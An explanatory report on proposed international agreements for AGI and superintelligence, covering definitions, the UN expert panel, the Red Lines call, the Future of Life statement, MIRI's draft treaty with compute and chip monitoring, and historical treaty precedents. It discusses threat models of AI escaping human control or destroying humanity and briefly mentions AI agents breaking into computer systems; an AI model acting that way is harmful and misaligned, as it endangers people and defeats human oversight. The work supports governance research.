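Governments can write a legal definition for one treaty even though researchers disagree, as the EU did with "general-purpose AI model". They would still have to agree among themselves, and a country with leading developers would want a definition that excluded its own companies' models.

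Drafters could set a threshold for AGI even though ability increases gradually and there may be no moment at which a system becomes AGI. People also mature gradually, yet countries set a voting age. Any line treats some nearly identical cases differently, and states accept that when the line is in roughly the right place. With AGI, however, drafters would have to draw several lines at once, for the tasks, the standard and the comparison group.

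Some people also fear that a debate on AGI would draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A small country may have only a few diplomats for all technology questions, and a year spent on hypothetical machines would leave them less time for biased software or access to computing power. The AI Act is evidence that one law can cover both, since it bans some kinds of social scoring and separately regulates the largest models. The summits are less encouraging, because severe risks lost most of their place on the agenda between Bletchley and Paris. So far, competition for attention has hurt work on severe risks at least as much as work on present harms.

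A category for AGI would also miss dangerous narrow systems, such as the protein program. Covering them would require either a clause like Bletchley's in the AGI treaty or a separate agreement.

### Could a treaty use the existing definitions?

Two research papers offer definitions precise enough to test. *Levels of AGI* (2023), from Google DeepMind, separates narrow systems from general ones and rates both on the same scale. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates the chess engine Stockfish as a Superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "Emerging" general system, one level below Competent.

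The paper's separate columns for narrow and general systems would be useful to drafters. A treaty could apply to general systems from the Competent level and to narrow systems in biology from the Expert level. But a general system counts as Competent if it reaches the median on "most" cognitive tasks, and the paper contains no fixed list of tasks, so governments would fight over the list as much as over the principle. Suppose a treaty listed 100 tasks in an annex and covered general systems that passed at least 51. A model that passed 50 would be exempt, but the treaty would cover the same model if the parties replaced one task it failed with one it could do.

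*A Definition of AGI* solves that problem by comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, which are fixed in advance. Unlike the standard in the Seoul commitments, this one does not change when a better model comes out. The paper gave GPT-4 a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 just under 60 per cent.

Its scoring fits a scientific definition better than a safety rule. One of the ten abilities is hearing. A model that matched an educated adult in the other nine but could not process sound would score 90 and would not be AGI, even if it could break into any bank's computer systems. A developer could leave out hearing to keep a model below the threshold. Lowering the pass mark to 80 would catch that model, but a developer could then leave out three abilities. The score for each ability is also capped, so a model gets the same 10 per cent for mathematics whether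 it equals an educated adult or surpasses every mathematician, and the abilities above the cap could be the most dangerous ones.

States could also appoint an expert panel under a treaty to decide whether a system counts as general. OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract changed their rights once OpenAI built AGI, announced in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached it. A panel would be harder to evade than a fixed test, but it would need access to the models, and governments would have to accept its verdict on their own companies.

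Glenn's slides include an alternative test that does not depend on the word "AGI". He cites the head of Microsoft AI as saying that people should shut a system down when, without human involvement, it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Testers could examine each ability separately, without comparing the system with an educated adult. As Glenn presents it, all four conditions must be met, so a system that did everything except set its own goals would not be shut down. A cautious treaty would impose some duties as soon as a system showed any one of these abilities, and require a shutdown only when it showed all four.

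## What agreements have been proposed for general AI and superintelligence?

The proposals range from a one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence to a full draft treaty that would stop the largest AI training runs and put most of the world's AI chips under international monitoring. States had adopted none of them by the end of November 2026.

The four main proposals date from 2025. In May a panel of experts recommended a UN framework convention on AGI. In September the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and in October the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature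 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What it forbids or requires | Who checks | Who may join | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's convention | AGI, in tiers of risk | Duties that rise with the risk, up to licences and red lines | An observatory, a certification system and perhaps a UN agency | UN member states | States add protocols |
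| Red Lines call | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | A ban on each | Not specified | All governments | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that far outperforms everyone at nearly all cognitive tasks | A ban on developing it | Not specified | Not specified | Ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²² operations, clusters above 16 leading chips, and some research | Permission, monitoring or a ban, depending on scale | The United States, China and a technical body | All countries | No end date; the United States and China can amend it |

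### The former presidents' panel

The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which commissioned the expert panel, is an association of former Assembly presidents. It is not a UN organ and cannot speak for the member states. Its name has caused confusion. For example, NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the panel's report as a warning from the United Nations.

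The former presidents met in Seoul in 2024 and asked for a report on AGI alone, because earlier international work had "focused more on narrower forms of AI". The futurist David Wood reproduces their mandate and much of the report in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). Jerome Glenn chaired the nine-member panel, which included Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese expert on AI policy. The panel thought AGI could emerge within the decade, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

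The panel's first request was for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, either the Security Council or a majority of member states can ask for one. The session would consider four measures:

- a **global observatory** to track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warning;
- an **international certification system** to check that an AGI is secure, controllable, honest and aligned with human values;
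- a **framework convention** that sorts AGI into tiers of risk, with shared standards and licences for some systems, joint research facilities for riskier ones, and red lines that no developer may cross;
- a **feasibility study** for a UN agency on AGI.

Only the convention would create binding duties. Certification has a more basic problem because, according to the panel's own report, leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. An inspector could certify a laboratory's physical security, but there is no accepted test for whether a system smarter than its examiners is honest. The panel responds by putting research on alignment and control first among the purposes of UN governance, so certification of the most capable systems would have to wait for that research to succeed.

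Wood supports the report but doubts that the Assembly will ever give the subject enough attention. The panel argued that the UN offers a neutral platform open to every country, and that governments should start immediately because building institutions takes years. These are reasons for the Assembly to act, but they don't show that 193 states will act faster than usual.

The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president in 2025. A year later, the special session was still only an item "for discussion" in Glenn's slides for the former presidents. Supporters had also asked for a session in an open letter through the Club of Rome, an international think tank. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) examines that letter. Glenn also suggested that a group of willing states propose the agency study, and that members of parliament from different countries jointly write model national laws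 for licensing AGI.

His list also includes a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI. José Villalobos, a Costa Rican member of the panel, was leading that work at the Future of Life Institute. The slides do not include the treaty's terms.

### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly's session in September 2025, calls for governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or computing's Turing Award. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

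A red line is a ban that applies in all circumstances. The organisers distinguish between red lines on how people use AI and red lines on what AI systems do. Their examples of uses to ban include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for social scoring, and using it to deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. One red line on system behaviour would ban the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. These lines depend on use or capability, so they could cover narrow systems as well as general ones.

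The organisers overstate how much has already been agreed on some of their examples. Their nuclear red line would cover "critical command-and-control decisions", which goes further than the statement by Biden and Xi, and their ban on mass surveillance comes from UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation.

The call doesn't specify which red lines governments should adopt, so a signatory who fears machine-made pandemics and one who fears police cameras can both support it without supporting the same treaty. The organisers say they deliberately endorse no particular line because scientists and diplomats must define the lines together. They also call red lines the "lowest common denominator" and say even rival governments can agree on them because they all want to avoid a disaster.

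Leaving governments to choose the red lines made it easier to gather signatures, but it also made the deadline very ambitious, because they had fifteen months to choose and define the lines and agree on enforcement. By comparison, the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons, another of the organisers' examples, since 2014 and have given themselves until 2028 to finish. With a month left before the red lines deadline, governments had not agreed on a general set. The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and at Bridgetown Guterres asked for a framework within another year.

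### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. Early signatories came from very different political camps and included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures.

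Under most technology laws, a product is legal until a regulator restricts it. The signatories want the reverse, so that nobody could build superintelligence until its supporters had shown both a scientific consensus that it is safe and public support. They do not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. If four-fifths of researchers thought superintelligence was safe, some governments might call that a consensus and others might not. Public support is even harder to judge, because Americans might approve of a project that Indians opposed.

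The Future of Life Institute has a reasonable reply to the complaint that these terms are too vague for a treaty. It intended the statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Politicians who privately share that view may keep quiet until they know many others hold it too. A short text serves this purpose better because each extra clause would give somebody a reason not to sign.

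Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a ban in the US Congress eleven months later. No country has yet joined the kind of agreement the signatories want.

### The MIRI draft's limits on training

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is by far the most detailed proposal. It defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, so in practice the treaty would rely on measurable limits and would presume that anyone who exceeded them without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

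| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Developers report all code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

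These limits are very low. The EU's stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls below the EU's threshold, but the treaty would ban it. A developer would need permission from both governments even to train a 2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a phone, on the same data.

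By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations in training. Many are free to download, so no treaty could remove them from use. The limit on further training is meant to stop developers from making them much more capable.

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what point training becomes dangerous, and because training methods keep improving. By their estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 produces roughly what a run of 3 × 10²⁴ did a year earlier. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a year's delay has already used up much of the draft's margin.

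A technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that it considered safe. Narrow systems would benefit most. For example, a protein-design program could exceed 10²⁴ operations with permission, though inspectors would also need to check whether it could design a toxin.

### Control of chips and research

Governments need to be able to find the computers used for training to enforce a limit on it, so the draft covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have to move these clusters into declared facilities open to inspection within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, for example to run existing models.

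The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. With the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The time needed to reach 10²² operations is therefore:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, about two years. A developer with a hidden cluster of this size could reach the level at which monitoring starts, but could not practically reach the banned level.

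Countries would also monitor new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused, which would give those countries a reason to join.

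The most controversial part is a ban on some research. If methods improve threefold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need only about 10²⁴ in two years. Eventually consumer computers would be enough, and governments would have to monitor homes as well as data centres. The restrictions would cover:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems;
- ways to spread training across scattered computers;
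- advances in making AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

Governments would not be allowed to fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited, and they would have to penalise anyone who carried it out. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

That line may be difficult to draw, because a better training method for a medical model may work equally well for a general one. Under the draft, a special division would settle borderline cases and answer researchers' questions. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, though they acknowledge that it remains unresolved whether this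 is constitutional when private citizens produce the information.

To detect secret research, officials could interview scientists, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring plausible. A group working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

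### Who would run the treaty

At first, the treaty's governing council would have two members, the United States and China. They would jointly appoint the head of the technical body, and each could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but amendments would take effect once the council agreed. Brazil, for example, might join and later be bound by new rules it had never voted on. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by saying that it reflects where power over AI lies and lets the treaty adapt quickly. They also leave room for more council members. They compare the council to the board that governs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the resemblance is loose because that board has 35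 members.

The United States and China would also do much of the checking, using their own intelligence services and all the information the technical body collects. Any country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another member state. But the council would have to approve the request unanimously, so either of its first two members could block an inspection on its own territory.

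Taiwan is a particular problem because the chipmaker TSMC is based there, but China would not accept Taiwan as an ordinary party. The draft suggests following Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

### Force, withdrawal and the end of the ban

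If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a necessary and proportionate attack or treat it as aggression. The council would review each attack afterwards.

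The draft allows these measures even against countries that never joined. The legal basis for this is weak. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not consented to it, and the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far self-defence extends to attacks that have not happened yet. Scher and colleagues respond that explicit rules would deter violations and limit abuse, and that states already take such action, citing the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Other governments may still consider such action illegal, despite the precedent.

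A country could leave the treaty after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. That might work for a small country, but it is harder to see who would make the United States or China comply.

The treaty has no expiry date, and the halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it cautiously. The parties would hold a conference every three years to review how the treaty was working.

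Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty's system for monitoring computers and tracking scientists could lend itself to authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. Someone who doubts this would expect the treaty to create the surveillance without averting a greater danger.

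They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and suggest reaching one in stages. The two governments might begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then share confidential information about their most consequential systems, and only later negotiate limits. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel that resembles the hotlines on the draft's list of early measures, but they have not agreed to any of the draft's limits.

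### Slowing down instead of stopping

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a less drastic proposal in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps, which were outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

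The first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone. The second might require government permission, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, not the pace of development.

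### What existing institutions can compel

Supporters of an international body for AI often name an existing organisation as a model. The four organisations they name most often differ greatly in their powers.

| Model | What it can require | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections and records, from states that have accepted them | Impose sanctions or use force |
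| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Notice from a member whose rules differ from its standards | Ground an aircraft or fine an airline |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Financial contributions from its members | Control research elsewhere |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Nothing | Recommend or enforce a policy |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the strongest of these and the most often cited. The former presidents' panel mentioned it as a possible model for a UN agency, and Glenn's slides quote Altman saying the world may need something like it. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to the MIRI draft. But it can only report violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea left the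 Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. The panel also warned that governing AGI would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy.

Much of the enforcement of ICAO's standards comes from its members. A country can refuse to recognise another's aircraft certificates if they fall below the minimum standards, so an airline that wants to fly abroad has a strong reason to meet the standards. Macron's proposal to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access would work in a similar way.

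A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory where countries developed advanced AI together instead of racing one another. The race would continue if companies outside the laboratory kept building their own models, and CERN, on which the proposal is modelled, has no power to stop physicists elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also object that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, so a joint project could fail as badly as a private one.

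The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel. The proposed AGI observatory would have a narrower subject and could issue warnings more quickly, but governments could still ignore it. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion article, argues that the scientific panel as currently organised is the wrong place to deal with AGI. Glenn would rather persuade the panel to set up a working group on AGI.

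## Should states agree on advanced AI early, or wait?

The case for starting negotiations early is stronger than the case for setting strict limits early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some harms from advanced AI could be permanent. But nobody yet has a reliable measure of danger on which to base a lasting limit, and states have seldom given up a technology they valued highly.

### What "early" can still mean

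States can no longer agree on general-purpose models before people use them widely, and AI agents have already broken into real computer systems. But states could still reach an agreement before anyone builds the systems that worry researchers most. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and by most definitions neither does AGI.

Even supporters of early action have trouble saying how advanced AI already is. In the Club of Rome's open letter, which Fucsko reproduces, the signatories write that current AI serves limited purposes such as medical diagnosis, but then write that the journal Nature has announced early forms of AGI. The first claim was already a poor description of the leading models.

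Governments that wait for an international agreement can still regulate AI at home. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers think domestic regulation is not enough, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking on developers will probably require cooperation, and because harm can cross borders. Strict European rules would not protect a hospital in Lyon from an AI agent released in a country with no rules.

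### Arguments for agreeing early

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the basic problem of timing. While a technology is new, a society can control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the second half of his dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Cars are an example. Cities could have planned around them in 1910, when few people foresaw smog and suburbs. By 1960 the harm was plain, but millions of people could not get to work without a car.

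Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise AI quickly, its workings are opaque, it spreads across many sectors, and its failures can cascade.

Taken alone, however, the dilemma is as much a reason against early rules as for them, because if control is easiest when knowledge is least, early rules will often have the wrong target. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. Part of his answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. According to Genus and Stirling, researchers on responsible innovation recognise this idea but undervalue his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. For AI, Collingridge's advice would favour early agreement on testing, incident reports and a procedure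 for changing the rules.

The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared it with about forty years of experience and found three kinds of risk that governments had handled fairly well:

- new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as factories that emit known pollutants;
- complex systems with several layers of safety built in, such as nuclear power and civil aviation;
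- risky scientific research, which funders can halt, as when biologists paused early genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s.

Parson placed AI among the technologies that are harder to regulate because they are so loosely defined that rules easily cover too much or too little. He wrote before today's general-purpose models, which fit that description even better. But frontier model training, like nuclear power, takes place in a small number of large facilities run by technically skilled organisations, and Parson identifies this concentration as one reason governments could control nuclear risks. The concentration may not last, and Scher and colleagues warn that some possible developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring. That is a reason to act while the facilities are still few and easy to find.

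Another reason to agree early is that once a technology is profitable, the companies that sell it and the people who rely on it will resist restrictions. The Club of Rome's letter put the expected investment by large technology companies at 650 billion dollars, although it described all of this as spending on AGI. One could reply that it is too late to act before these interests form, and that they don't always oppose control. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it saw that regulation could create a market for substitutes. An AI laboratory has no obvious substitute to sell if a treaty stops it from training a stronger model, but it might still accept testing rules that let it keep selling and that also bind its competitors.

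States may also bargain more fairly while they don't know who will lead. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes two versions of this idea. Behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the parties don't know their own roles in society. Behind a "veil of uncertainty", they know their roles but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect them over time. Only the second version fits AI, because the American and Chinese governments know their present positions but can't be sure who will lead in 2030. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

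MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this to a race for superintelligence. Suppose that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China 20 per cent, and that the winner would control everything. Both could prefer a guaranteed split of 80 to 20, provided that each cares more about securing some share than about getting the last part of it. One way to express this is to let the value of a share be its square root:

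- China's guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2.
- The American share is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89, while an 80 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.8.

After the race, the winner already has everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing.

The bargain breaks down if both sides are too confident. With the same square-root values, if the United States rates its chances of winning at 80 per cent, it will accept no less than 64 per cent of the gains, because √0.64 = 0.8. If China rates its own chances at 70 per cent, it will want at least 49 per cent. These shares add up to 113 per cent, so no split satisfies both. The winner might also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that credible commitments would be very hard to make and suggest that AI itself might help, though this is speculative. The argument works better for smaller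 exchanges, such as sharing test results each month, because each side can stop if the other does.

Some harms, such as the release of an engineered virus, cannot be undone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half put at least a 10 per cent chance on humans losing control of future AI and suffering extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

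MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the argument that governments should work on alignment and postpone most other preparation. If superintelligence turns out to be badly misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. They accept this argument for some problems, but not for those that arrive before superintelligence. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence built there later would work for that group. An agreement can also do lasting damage, for example if governments build a surveillance system to enforce it and then keep the system for other purposes. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a better argument for agreements that the parties can review and end than for permanent ones.

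The simplest argument for an early start is that negotiation is slow.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time from first talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | December 1959 | June 1961 | 3 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 1 year and 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
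| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 32 years so far |
| Autonomous weapons talks | May 2014 | No treaty; an instrument is due by 2028 | None | More than 12 years so far |

"Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said after the autonomous weapons conference in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the table also supports a different explanation: treaties are delayed until states have the political will to agree. The autonomous weapons talks started early and still produced no binding rules, because a few military powers did not want them. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have not.

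American and Soviet negotiators finished the Outer Space Treaty in about seven months, partly because the UN General Assembly had already adopted a declaration containing the treaty's main principles in 1963. Early talks on AI could similarly give governments a text to use if an accident suddenly created the political will for an agreement, though the talks would not create that will themselves.

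### Arguments for waiting

Critics of an early treaty ask what exactly it would regulate. Parson describes how one name, such as "artificial intelligence", can come to cover many different activities with different risks. Politicians then argue about the name, and researchers get around the rules, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Waiting may not produce an agreed definition of AGI, which researchers have argued about for over twenty years, and states can regulate particular uses or measurable features without one. But a treaty that required AI systems to be honest and controllable would be impossible to apply today. It might work in five years if researchers had learned to measure those qualities by then. States could agree now to fund that research and postpone the requirement.

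A related danger is choosing a measure that soon stops working. Suppose negotiators set a ceiling of 10²⁵ training operations and the treaty takes three years to enter into force. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, a run at the ceiling would by then achieve as much as a much larger run at the start:

10²⁵ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶

The treaty would permit models effectively 27 times larger than its drafters had intended. Finke favours an international limit but accepts that a cap on compute would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and methods.

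Something similar happened with warships after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the number and size of the main naval powers' battleships. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed by building cruisers of almost exactly the maximum size. Three of the powers extended the limits to cruisers in 1930, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

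Drafters can let the parties revise a limit without negotiating a new treaty. This answers much of the objection that limits become outdated, but the parties may not agree to a revision. A country whose companies had learned to train powerful models below the limit would have a reason to vote against lowering it.

A limit would also delay benefits, and poorer countries could suffer most. Suppose advanced AI would raise a poor country's economic growth from 4 to 6 per cent a year. If a treaty delayed this by five years, the country's income at the end of that period would be about 9 per cent lower than without the delay. Some of that loss would fall on clinics and schools that have too few trained staff.

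Supporters of a limit can answer that it need not affect existing models. For many countries, the immediate obstacles to using AI are electricity, internet connections and software that works in their languages, rather than the lack of a more powerful model. These countries would also suffer from a global catastrophe despite having earned little from the technology that caused it. But today's cheap models draw on methods that developers first used in the most advanced ones, so a long halt to advanced development would eventually slow progress everywhere. A fair treaty would have to offer these countries access or money in return for accepting a limit.

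Poorer countries have another reason for caution, because an early agreement could make today's ranking of countries in AI permanent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five states as nuclear powers and required all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let only the United States and China train the largest models would divide countries in a similar way.

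The gap between the leaders in AI and other countries could grow even faster without an agreement, and a treaty could oblige the leaders to share what they have. The nuclear powers made similar promises to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament, but they set no date for disarming. Frustration over this helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 95 states have signed, according to Finke. Countries that agree to stay behind in AI would therefore be wise to ask for specific amounts and deadlines.

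A weak treaty may reduce the pressure for a strong one. States concluded the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Nobody can tell whether, without the weaker text, states would have accepted inspections in 1972 or ended up with no ban at all. The more limited lesson for AI is that diplomats who settle for a weak text should include in it a date for negotiating stronger rules, because governments have little reason to return to the subject once they have announced a success.

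### Antarctica, outer space and blinding lasers

Supporters of early action often cite three treaties that states concluded before rivals had fully exploited a territory or a weapon.

When twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, they knew the continent mainly as a place for research. Seven of them claimed parts of it, but nobody knew what minerals it held or could have mined them profitably. The treaty banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, and froze the territorial claims without requiring countries to give them up. Despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let their stations be inspected at any time.

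AI is very different from the case of the Antarctic Treaty, because companies already earn large sums from AI. Two of the treaty drafters' methods could still be useful. They left their main dispute, over territorial claims, unresolved, and governments could do the same with the question of how soon AGI will arrive. They also left mining for later, and the parties agreed to ban it in 1991, before anyone had started.

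The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came ten years after the first satellite and two years before the first Moon landing. The parties promised not to claim the Moon or planets as territory and not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. They gave up little, because bombs in orbit had few military advantages over missiles launched from the ground, and the treaty did not ban those missiles or spy satellites.

The space race resembles AI more closely, since two great powers were competing for prestige and security without knowing who would win. But governments ran the space race themselves and had no mass market to protect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so rules that states adopt early can outlive the conditions in which they were written. Gaps can last just as long, and the treaty still does not settle who owns material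 mined in space. In 2015, the United States passed a national law giving its companies ownership of what they extract.

States knew much more about **blinding lasers** when they banned them in 1995. Armies had built prototypes, and doctors could describe the injury precisely. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they valued more, including those that measure distance, guide bombs or disable sensors. The United States, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy about six weeks before the conference adopted one.

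This is a good model for banning a single repugnant use of AI, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but a poor one for restricting general-purpose AI, because a system that can do something terrible can also do many useful things. Autonomous weapons fall in between because they are a recognisable kind of weapon, like blinding lasers, but several armies consider them too valuable to give up.

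### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in June 1946, ten months after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the UN. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

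The plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project and admit inspectors while its rival still had the weapon. The Soviet Union instead proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss control. In December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

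Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which included secrecy rules, during the same negotiations. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the act also gave the government a monopoly over bomb material. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

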